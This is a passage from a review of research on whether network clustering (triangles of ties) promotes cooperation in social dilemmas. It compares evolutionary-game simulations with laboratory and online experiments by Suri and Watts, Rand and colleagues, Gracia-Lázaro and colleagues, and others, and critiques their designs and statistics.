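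Payoffs were again 1, T and 0, added up over all neighbours. Each player compared its total with that of a random neighbour and, if the neighbour had earned more, copied it with a probability that rose with the difference. On the most clustered networks, almost everyone cooperated up to T = 2, while without clustering cooperation declined steadily as T rose. But between T = 2 and 2.5, cooperation on the highly clustered networks collapsed to zero, while some cooperators survived at higher values of T on the others.

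Assenza and colleagues explain both parts of this result by looking at which players cooperate. Players with few ties mostly copy a hub, but if they are also tied to one another, they earn something from each other too and are slower to follow when the hub starts to defect. On networks without triangles, as the temptation to defect rises, defection spreads to the less connected players first and the hubs last, so cooperation declines gradually. On networks with many triangles, defection spreads among players of every degree at about the same temptation.

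The result seems to conflict with that of Roca and colleagues, who found almost no benefit in the prisoner's dilemma under the same kind of copying. But their networks had no hubs, and they averaged over many games in which cooperators lose something to defectors. Hubs alone may not be enough to sustain cooperation. In the simulations in *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks* (2017), cooperators started in compact groups, which tended to survive if they had more than about 1,000 members, average clustering was above 0.5 and degrees were not too unequal.

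### Conditional cooperators after a shock

In all these models, players copy successful players. In *Clustered Networks Protect Cooperation Against Catastrophic Collapse*, Spencer (2018) instead simulated conditional cooperators with threshold rules. Everyone cooperates at first, then a random part of the population defects for six rounds, whatever their neighbours do. Spencer measured how large this shock must be to push cooperation permanently below 15 per cent.

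The first networks consisted of five cliques of ten. Spencer then moved ties at random to distant people, which lowered the clustering coefficient. When players required 60 per cent of their neighbours to cooperate, the size of the shock that society could withstand rose almost linearly once clustering passed about 0.35. When they required 80 per cent, the rise began only at about 0.75. Networks of 20 cliques gave similar results, as did a real network of 1,421 Norwegian company directors, in which those who sat on the same board were tied. When players were satisfied with very few cooperating neighbours, clustering offered no extra protection, because cooperation recovered from almost any shock.

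A clique protects cooperation because it can recover when a shock hits few of its members. Under the 80 per cent rule, a member of a clique of ten cooperates only if at least eight of his nine neighbours do. If the shock hits one member, the other nine keep cooperating and the clique recovers. If it hits two, the other eight each see only seven cooperators, and the whole clique defects for good. The table gives the approximate size of the shock that leaves 15 per cent of a large society cooperating, or fewer than 15 per cent in the last row.

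| Each player has nine neighbours | Shock |
|---|---|
| Separate cliques of ten | 30 per cent |
| Separate triangle-free sets of 18, with everyone tied to the opposite half | 22 per cent |
| Neighbours redrawn every round | 2 per cent is more than enough |

Most of the protection comes from separation, which stops a local collapse from spreading. Triangles add to this protection because they allow a closed community to be smaller, and a smaller community is more likely to contain at most one defector.

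Spencer's simulations also start from full cooperation. Under a majority rule, the same structure would protect a society of defectors equally well.

### What else changes when clustering changes

Spencer points out that moving ties at random also gives people unequal numbers of neighbours, as it did in Wang and Su's small-world networks. *Cipolla's game* (2019) therefore modifies the procedure so that everyone keeps the same number. Random ties also make communities less closed and shorten the distances between people, either of which could affect cooperation.

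Even when a lattice and a random network have the same degree, they differ in more than the number of triangles. On a lattice where each person has eight neighbours, each neighbour has seven other ties, of which an average of three lead to fellow neighbours. The eight neighbours' remaining 32 ties reach only 16 people further out, because many of them lead to the same person. On a random network, up to 56 people would be two steps away. Triangles account for the fall from 56 to 32, and loops of four for the fall from 32 to 16.

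Kuperman and Risau-Gusman came closer to isolating the effect of clustering. They repeatedly picked two ties, one between A and B and one between C and D, and replaced them with ties between A and D and between C and B, which left everyone's degree unchanged. By accepting mainly swaps that raised clustering, they produced networks with whatever clustering coefficient they wanted. They started from rings and lattices in which each player had four, six or eight neighbours, and had 1,000 to 5,000 players copy their highest-scoring neighbour in a donation game.

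When half the players cooperated at first, the original rings and lattices ended with more cooperators than random networks. Among networks between these extremes, more clustering did not always mean more cooperation. Networks derived from a ring also had less cooperation than networks derived from a lattice with the same degree and clustering coefficient, so these two features together do not determine the outcome. On a ring, a few random ties abruptly reduced cooperation, probably because a patch of cooperators can expand only at its two ends, where a small disturbance can stop it.

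When only 10 per cent cooperated at first, cooperators survived in more runs on random networks than on rings or lattices. The reason is the size of the smallest group of cooperators that can grow. When b/c is above the degree, a cooperator earns more than a defector if he has just one more cooperating neighbour than the defector does.

- On a lattice with eight neighbours, three adjacent cooperators have at most two cooperating neighbours each, while some defector touches all three. The group dies out. Four cooperators in a square have three each and no defector touches more than two, so the square grows.
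- On a random network, three cooperators in a chain are usually enough. The middle one has two cooperating neighbours and the defectors around him have one, so they copy him and form a star. The star can then expand if ties happen to connect its outer members.

With 1,000 players and 10 per cent cooperators, a lattice has about a 10 per cent chance of containing even one such square. On a random network where each player has eight neighbours, about 19 cooperators can be expected to have at least two cooperating neighbours. If half the players cooperate, a lattice almost certainly contains many such squares. These figures overstate the chance of success on both networks, since other cooperators nearby can raise a defector's earnings enough to destroy the group. But they show how triangles can hinder cooperation when cooperators are rare and help it when cooperators are common.

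A fair test of clustering must hold constant the size of the network, each player's degree, the copying rule, the payoffs and the starting share of cooperators. It should also use several differently built networks at each level of clustering, because changing the number of triangles also changes the distances between players, the longer loops or the communities.

### Which assumptions predict the direction

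On regular networks where copying involves chance, whether clustering helps or hurts cooperation depends largely on how much an extra cooperating neighbour is worth. Triangles help cooperators form groups, which gives more cooperating neighbours both to the cooperators and to the defectors at the edge of the groups. The table gives the value of an extra cooperating neighbour as a multiple of what two cooperators earn from each other.

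| Game | Worth to a cooperator | Worth to a defector | Effect of a lattice with triangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, T = 0.65, S = −0.65 | 1.65 | 0.65 | more cooperation |
| Donation game, b/c = 3.33 | 1.43 | 1.43 | almost none |
| Snowdrift, T = 1.5, S = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | less cooperation |

In a donation game the two values are always equal, so this consideration favours neither side. The argument that triangles promote cooperation in a true social dilemma must then rest on something else, such as a conscience that turns the game into a stag hunt, or a rule that players copy whoever does best.

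When players copy their most successful neighbour, this rule can affect cooperation more than the game's payoffs do, because a cooperator at the edge of a patch of cooperators copies a high-scoring one inside it despite his own poor result. Triangles in the network then promote cooperation even in the snowdrift game, if the population starts with enough cooperators to form a viable patch. Roca and colleagues doubt that any general law will cover such different cases, and recommend modelling the particular game, network and way of changing behaviour in each application.

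## Experiments with people

Whether clustering affects cooperation depends on how people decide to cooperate, and theories differ on how they do so. Experimenters can study both questions by placing people on networks that differ only in how their ties are arranged and recording what each person responds to.

### Five networks with the same degree

Suri and Watts tested clustering directly on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market where people do short tasks for small payments. Their game, the running example in this report, had 24 players and lasted ten rounds. After each round, players saw their neighbours' contributions and their own total earnings, but not what their neighbours earned or which of them were tied to each other.

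Suri and Watts started with four separate cliques and swapped ties between them, so that everyone kept five neighbours while the number of triangles fell. The last column of the table comes from later games with planted players.

| Network | Clustering coefficient | Games with people only | Extra points from people per extra planted point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate cliques | 1.00 | 4 | 1.04 |
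| Two separate pairs of joined cliques | 0.80 | 3 | 1.09 |
| Cliques joined in a cycle | 0.60 | 8 | 1.38 |
| Small world | 0.41 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Random regular | 0.09 | 4 | 1.00 |

In the 23 games with people only, contributions declined similarly on all five networks. Suri and Watts compared the networks in each round with a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks the contributions and checks whether any network's ranks are unusually high or low. The smallest P value was 0.17, in round 8, so a difference at least that large would arise about one time in six even if the network had no effect. Contributions tended to stay higher on networks where people gave more in the first round, but first-round contributions cannot depend on how the neighbours behave. When Suri and Watts shifted the contribution curves to a common starting point, the differences shrank further. They also found no difference between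 networks in the spread of individual contributions, or in how many groups of six reached a given average.

### Neighbours who never change

The null result could mean that people don't respond to their neighbours at all. To test this, Suri and Watts ran 30 more games in which a computer secretly played four of the 24 positions and always contributed either 10 points or nothing. Each person had exactly one computer player as a neighbour, except on the random network, where this was not quite true.

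Planted contributors raised the contributions of the other 20 players on every network, and planted free riders lowered them. But the effect was about as large on the random network as in the cliques, which have more than ten times as many triangles.

A linear response would produce equal effects. Suppose each person gives s more points for each one-point rise in his neighbours' average. He has one planted neighbour and four human ones, so once contributions settle, the 20 people together give s/(1 − 0.8s) extra points for each extra planted point, on any of these networks. The ratios in the table correspond to s between 0.49 and 0.66. They show no trend with clustering, and the differences between them may well be noise, since each ratio comes from only two to four games with planted contributors.

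Clustering made neighbours more alike, as the reinforcement argument assumes. Two people with a tie to each other contributed more similar amounts than two people without one, even when both had the same planted neighbour. Their contributions converged at a high level next to a contributor and at a low level next to a free rider, and the average did not change.

### How far a contribution spreads

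In a third series of 20 games, Suri and Watts placed the four planted contributors in two adjacent pairs, so some people had two planted neighbours and others were two steps from the nearest planted player. They left out the network of separate cliques, where nobody can be two steps from anyone.

People with two planted contributors as neighbours gave more than people with none, but less than people with one had given in the previous series. Suri and Watts suggest that too many reliable contributors invite free riding. If so, a second contributing neighbour reduces giving, whereas under a threshold rule the second is the one who prompts a person to contribute. Contributors would then do more good when scattered than when grouped, so Suri and Watts recommend spreading subsidised contributors widely.

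People two steps away from the planted players gave slightly less than people in the same positions had given in the games without planted players. Fatigue or experience is unlikely to explain this, because when people played more ordinary games at the end of the study, they gave, if anything, slightly more than in the earlier ones.

This rules out strong contagion, but a weak form would have been hard to detect. If the planted players gave 5 points more than the people they replaced and s was 0.55, someone with two planted neighbours would give 1.1 points more. A person two steps away from the planted players would give 0.12 points more for each neighbour who had two planted neighbours. Even with three such neighbours, the increase would be less than 0.4 points on a scale of 10, and average contributions varied considerably between groups.

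The finding conflicts with Fowler and Christakis's claim that cooperation spreads three steps. They based that claim on a reanalysis of a laboratory experiment by Fehr and Gächter in which people joined a new random group of four every round. Suri and Watts object to how the reanalysis measures distance. Each person appears in the data once per round, so the distance between two people partly reflects the passage of time, during which someone who gave more in one round keeps giving more in the next. Suri and Watts accept that the effect of generous group members can last for three rounds, but not that it spreads across three ties of a fixed network.

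Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013), in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, co-written with Fowler and Christakis, defend the claim that cooperation is contagious. They point out that people placed with high contributors gave more in later rounds, and that random assignment rules out the usual alternative explanation, that generous people seek one another's company. They also cite three experiments on fixed networks. Much of the dispute is about the meaning of "contagion". Suri and Watts also found that people respond to their direct neighbours, but they reserve the word for an effect that passes through one person to another who has no tie to the source. The contagion argument for network effects depends on this stronger kind of contagion.

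### How much the null result rules out

With so few games, only a large effect of clustering could have shown up. Each game can be counted as one observation, since its players influence one another. A standard rank test comparing the four games in cliques with the four on the random network then gives P = 0.03 if every game on one network has higher contributions than every game on the other, and P = 0.06 if a single pair of games is out of order. A difference of one point in the average contribution could easily have gone unnoticed. The games were also not fully independent, because all the players came from a panel of 152 people, some of whom played as many as 40 times. However, experienced players gave neither more nor less than new ones.

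Several theories predicted that clustering would make no difference in this game. Under weak selection, its b/c of 3.33 is far below the threshold of 7.86, and triangles make no difference. A linear response also predicts equal averages. Enforcement was unlikely to work either, because players knew the game would end after ten rounds. They also could not see whether their neighbours knew one another, so they had no reason to fear that those neighbours would act together.

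The result counts most against the informal reinforcement argument, which makes no exception for low returns or short games. The planted players are more informative here than the overall comparison, because they show that people were conditional cooperators and that triangles made them more alike, yet contributions were no higher.

### Earlier comparisons of clustered networks

Cassar (2007), in *Coordination and cooperation in local, random and small world networks*, had people play a prisoner's dilemma on a ring, a random network and a small-world network made by rewiring a few of the ring's ties. Cooperation was hard to reach on all three and lowest on the small world. In a coordination game, significantly more people on the small world chose the option that paid everyone most. Later writers have sometimes reversed the prisoner's dilemma result when citing it, including Choi, Gallo and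 Kariv (2015) in their survey *Networks in the laboratory*. That survey also reports that cooperation fell to between 20 and 30 per cent by the last rounds.

Each game had 18 players with four neighbours on average and lasted 80 rounds. Clustering was highest on the ring, at 0.5, and lowest on the random networks, where it fell to 0.06. The small world was in between, so cooperation did not simply rise or fall with clustering. In Cassar's statistical model, clustering nevertheless had a significant negative effect on cooperation, and the average distance between players had a significant positive effect.

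Suri and Watts doubt that either effect is real. Cassar compared total cooperation over all 80 rounds, which treats the rounds as independent evidence, although a group that starts with high cooperation tends to maintain it. The gap between networks was already about as large in the first 20 rounds as at the end. The effect of clustering also disappeared once the model controlled for the session in which a game took place. These objections are convincing and leave no reliable difference in either direction. Cassar's payoffs are also equivalent to a donation game with b/c = 4, whereas on a ring of 18 players with four neighbours each, weak selection would favour cooperation only if b/c were above 6.4.

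Kirchkamp and Nagel, also in 2007, compared more sharply contrasting networks, in which players either had four neighbours each in a regular network or were divided into two or three separate cliques. Choi and colleagues report that the structure had no effect. However, the players were not told the payoff rules and had to infer them from what they and their neighbours earned, so some of their choices were probably attempts to work out the game.

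### Twelve hundred students in Aragón

Some simulations suggest that cooperators need large populations to form patches. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* with 1,229 pupils from 42 Spanish high schools, who all played at the same time. They placed 625 pupils on a square lattice with four neighbours each and 604 on an irregular network where each pupil had between 2 and 16 neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and anyone facing a defector got nothing. Each player had to choose the same action towards all neighbours.

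On both networks, about 60 per cent of participants cooperated at first. The share soon dropped to about 40 per cent and then fell slowly to about 30. Cooperation levels over time were nearly identical on the two networks, and so was the distribution of individual behaviour, which ranged from people who almost never cooperated to people who almost always did.

After 51 rounds, the same pupils played another 59 with neighbours who changed every round. Cooperation started at the low level it had reached by the end of the fixed-network rounds. This comparison is weaker than the one between the networks, because everyone played with fixed neighbours first and may have carried over what they had learned.

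Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues conclude that population structure has little relevance for human cooperation. Their experiment cannot support this conclusion for clustering, because it compares equal with unequal numbers of neighbours, and both networks probably had almost no clustering. A lattice with four neighbours per person has no triangles, and a random network with the same degrees as the irregular one would have a clustering coefficient of only about 0.01.

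The experiment does, however, give good evidence about how people choose. Players saw their neighbours' choices and their payoffs, adjusted for each neighbour's number of ties. Contrary to the copying models, payoff differences did not predict what a player did next. Neighbours' choices did predict it, but mainly for players who had just cooperated, who were more likely to cooperate again the more of their neighbours had done so. Players who had just defected were, if anything, less likely to cooperate when many of their neighbours had. Researchers call people who play this way moody conditional cooperators.

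### A model built on observed behaviour

The same research group had already predicted that the two networks would behave alike. In *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012), Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues took the players' rules from an experiment on a lattice with eight neighbours, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*. In one version of the model, 59 per cent of players are mostly defectors, who cooperate a third of the time, and 5 per cent are mostly cooperators, who do so two thirds of the time. The remaining 36 per cent are moody conditional cooperators. If x is the share of a player's neighbours who cooperated last round, he cooperates with probability

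- 0.345 + 0.64x if he cooperated last round,
- 0.224 − 0.072x if he defected.

After cooperating, a player cooperates again 35 per cent of the time if none of his neighbours cooperated and almost always if they all did. After defecting, he cooperates only 15 to 22 per cent of the time.

To predict the long-run level without any network, let every player's neighbours cooperate at the population's average rate c. If P is the share of conditional cooperators who cooperate, then

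P = (0.224 − 0.072c)/(0.879 − 0.712c) and c = 0.231 + 0.361P.

The solution is c = 0.34. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues simulated 10,000 players on lattices, random networks and networks with hubs, and all ended up close to what such a calculation predicts. One of the lattices had eight neighbours per player, which on the usual grid means a clustering coefficient of 0.43, so this result covers a network with triangles.

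Assortment could still affect cooperation in the model, because players who have just cooperated respond strongly to cooperating neighbours, while those who have just defected hardly respond at all. But if the share of cooperators among a conditional cooperator's neighbours is 10 percentage points higher when he has just cooperated than when he has just defected, cooperation among such players rises by only about 1.5 points in the next round. Triangles would have to sort these players very strongly to have a noticeable effect on average cooperation.

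Behaviour was also similar across structures in other analyses. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) fits the Aragón data with a different model, in which people weigh self-interest against conformity, and describes the same decline on both networks. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, used data from 400 people, with 15 groups on a fixed lattice and 10 groups in which each person's neighbours changed after every round. They too conclude that the way people update their choices does not promote cooperation on networks.

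The model takes its probabilities from games with particular payoffs and does not predict how those probabilities would change if the payoff for cooperating were higher, a serious limitation that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues acknowledge. It also keeps the share of each type constant, so it does not reproduce the slow decline in cooperation in the experiment, which they attribute to conditional cooperators who gradually stop cooperating.

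### Fixed ties and high returns

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, argued that most earlier experiments had failed because their returns were too low. In the theory of weak selection, cooperation is favoured only if the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, exceeds the number of neighbours, k. In Cassar's games the two were equal. In Suri and Watts's game b/c was 3.33 and k was 5. Rand and colleagues put the ratio at 2.67, which would be right for four neighbours.

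In the first experiment, 109 people at Yale played 50 rounds on small rings, with one neighbour on each side. In each round they chose between doing nothing and paying 20 points, or 10 per neighbour, to give each neighbour 60. The benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was therefore 6, and the number of neighbours (k) was 2. Players kept the same positions in seven sessions and were reshuffled every round in the other six. Cooperation did not decline significantly on the fixed rings but fell on the reshuffled ones, and in the second half of the game it was significantly higher on the fixed rings (P = 0.039).

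A larger online experiment with 1,163 people varied both b/c and k. Its rings had about 24 players, and the games lasted 15 rounds, though players did not know how long they would last. The table shows where b/c exceeded k and gives each ring's clustering coefficient.

| Neighbours | Clustering coefficient | b/c = 2 | b/c = 4 | b/c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | 0.5 | no | no | yes |
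| 6 | 0.6 | no | no | no |

Rand and colleagues ran four sessions in each of the nine conditions. In the three marked "yes", cooperation fell at first and then levelled off, with no trend in the second half of the game (P = 0.838). In the other six, it kept falling (P = 0.028). By the last round, cooperation was significantly higher in the first three conditions than in the other six (P = 0.002). The difference remained significant after adjusting for b/c itself, though less clearly (P = 0.047). Cooperation was no higher when b/c equalled k than when b/c was below k. The stricter thresholds for 24 players (2.2 for two neighbours and 5.5 for four) divide the nine conditions in the same way.

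Cooperators also came to have a larger share of cooperating neighbours than defectors did, but only where b/c was above k. This difference is r, the measure of assortment in the inequality rb > c. Defectors earned significantly more than cooperators in the six unfavourable conditions, but not in the three favourable ones. Another 12 sessions repeated the three favourable conditions with reshuffled positions. Cooperation declined in these sessions, and by the last round it was lower than on the fixed rings (P = 0.033).

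This is good evidence that fixed ties can stabilise cooperation when returns are high and neighbours few, but it is not evidence that clustering, in the sense of triangles, does so. A reshuffled ring has as many triangles as a fixed one, so comparing them isolates the effect of keeping the same neighbours. Comparing different rings changes clustering and degree together, and cooperation never stabilised in the rings with the most triangles. Two of the three favourable conditions, and the whole Yale experiment, had no triangles. When Rand and colleagues write that "clustering" sustained cooperation, they mean patches of cooperators, and they illustrate these patches with a ring where everyone has two neighbours and the clustering coefficient is 0.

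It is also unclear whether people followed the copying rule that gives the condition b/c > k. Players in a fixed ring can reward and punish the same neighbours over time, which they can't do in a reshuffled one, so reciprocity would also lead to more cooperation in the fixed ring. Rand and colleagues reply that cooperation declined in earlier experiments that also had fixed neighbours. But most of those experiments had lower returns relative to the number of neighbours, and reciprocity should also work better when returns are high and each person has few partners to track.

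They also offer an explanation that does not depend on copying. If b/c is above k, a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour earns more than he would if everyone defected, so people who cooperate as long as they don't lose by it can easily continue. In Suri and Watts's game, a full contributor needs two contributing neighbours to reach the 10 points he would get if everyone free rode. If people cooperate as long as they don't lose by it, triangles should be most useful when b/c is somewhat below k, because three people who all know one another can then support each other. A ring with four neighbours each and b/c = 4 is close to this case, since one cooperating neighbour only just covers the cost. Cooperation still declined there and in the other conditions with b/c at or below k, but the experiment had no unclustered network of the same degree, so it cannot show whether triangles slowed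 the decline.

The Aragón games are the hardest evidence for Rand and colleagues to explain. Under the general version of their condition, the payoffs gave a b/c ratio of 17/3, or about 5.7, well above the lattice's four neighbours, and players could see their neighbours' payoffs. Cooperation should have stabilised at a high level, but it fell to about 30 per cent. Rand and colleagues reply that each network was run only once and that teenagers may experiment more than adults. Theory predicts that random changes of behaviour break up groups of cooperators. In Rand and colleagues' own experiments, cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched to defection 5.1 per cent of the time in favourable conditions and 14.1 per cent in unfavourable ones. At a rate of 5.1 per cent, the required b/c rises to 3.35 for two neighbours and 4.99 for four, which their favourable conditions still meet. But the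 low rate could be as much a result of stable cooperation as a cause of it, because people may experiment less when cooperation is going well.

### When people choose their partners

The freedom to drop a partner matters more than clustering in these experiments. Choi and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Rand, Arbesman and Christakis in which mutual cooperation paid each player 50 and a cooperator lost 50 when paired with a defector. Cooperation stayed at about 60 per cent when players could revise 30 per cent of possible ties each round. It was significantly lower when ties were fixed, when they changed at random, and when players could revise only 10 per cent of them.

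Wang, Suri and Watts reported similar results in 2012. Their players began in cliques or on random regular networks with five neighbours each. The returns were equivalent to a b/c of 2.2, far below what cooperation would require with fixed ties, but letting players change partners still promoted cooperation. A player who has to treat all his neighbours alike can punish a defector without harming anyone else only by cutting the tie. Choi and colleagues report that the chance to gain cooperative partners also led defectors to start cooperating, even when many of their current neighbours were defecting. Nectunt's *Dynamic Networks & Reputation*, a summary of another experiment on changing networks, attributes most of the effect to reputation.

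In most of these studies, the payoffs made almost any tie worth keeping, so players ended up with too many ties for their networks to show whether cooperative groups contain more triangles. Gallo and Yan (2015) avoided this problem by setting payoffs so that two defectors each lost as much from a tie as two cooperators each gained. They found more cooperation where networks were denser and more clustered.

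When people choose their partners, a correlation between clustering and cooperation could easily arise because cooperation causes clustering. Cooperators who accept one another and reject defectors will end up tied to one another, and many mutual ties within a group create many triangles. Corten and colleagues raise the same possibility for the widely observed link between close-knit groups and cooperation. To test whether clustering causes cooperation, an experimenter has to assign the triangles. When Suri and Watts did so, average contributions did not change measurably.

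### Testing the reputation argument

Corten and colleagues tested whether people cooperate more when news of their behaviour reaches third parties. Their 156 subjects played in 26 groups of six for 40 periods. In each period, everyone played a separate prisoner's dilemma with each of two other members and could treat the two differently. In half the groups, players learned only the outcomes of their own games, while in the other half they saw every game in the group.

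Two players earned 40 points each if both cooperated and 20 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 60 and the other player earned nothing. In Raub and Weesie's model, cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 5/7 if players see only their own games, and at least 1/2 if they see all games.

Full information made no clear difference to cooperation. Cooperation was slightly lower with full information in 14 groups at one university (P = 0.28) and slightly higher in 12 groups at another (P = 0.2). Across all 26 groups, it hardly differed (P = 0.82). In the first meetings between players, where fear of a bad reputation should already have had an effect, cooperation was if anything lower with full information.

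Corten and colleagues argue that they had enough groups to find an effect. In an earlier experiment, Rapoport and others had found cooperation about 19 percentage points higher with shared information, though they reported no significance test. Five groups would probably have been enough to detect an effect of that size, but not necessarily a smaller one.

The length of the game is a more serious problem for the test. A discount factor of 1/2 corresponds to an expected two periods of play, and one of 5/7 to 3.5. With 40 periods ahead of them, players had enough to lose by defecting in either condition, so the extra information should have mattered mainly near the end. The main analysis leaves out the last five periods. Corten and colleagues reason that cooperation should be more common in general when the requirement for sustaining it is easier to meet. Their result counts against that general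 prediction, but hardly against the claim that closure helps when people are impatient or meet rarely. Everyone could meet everyone in both conditions, so the experiment varied information, not the number of triangles.

They also consider whether mistakes could cancel the benefit. If everybody sees one player defect by accident, they may all punish him, and cooperation can collapse throughout the group. Shared information would then make groups differ more without raising average cooperation. The article reports this pattern in one of its two experiments, but the standard deviations in its table show the opposite, so this evidence is unreliable. In a related experiment on trust, Buskens and others found that people used information about a partner's past, but there was much less evidence that they behaved well to protect their own reputation.

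A newer experiment found that network structure affected cooperation when players who defected risked losing their relationships. *Cooperation and Cognition in Social Networks* (Gallo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) builds on the theory of favour exchange by Jackson, Rodríguez and Tan, in which one refused favour can set off a chain of broken ties. Cooperation was higher on networks where it is an equilibrium under the theory than on networks where it is not. Among the networks where it is an equilibrium, cooperation was higher when players could easily work out the consequences of defecting.

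This supports the enforcement argument more than any of the experiments with fixed neighbours. The support is not specific to triangles, however, because cooperation can be an equilibrium on a ring without triangles as long as everyone has enough ties to lose. The finding about ease of calculation may also help explain the null result of Corten and colleagues, who suspect that their subjects had more information about other people's games than they could process.
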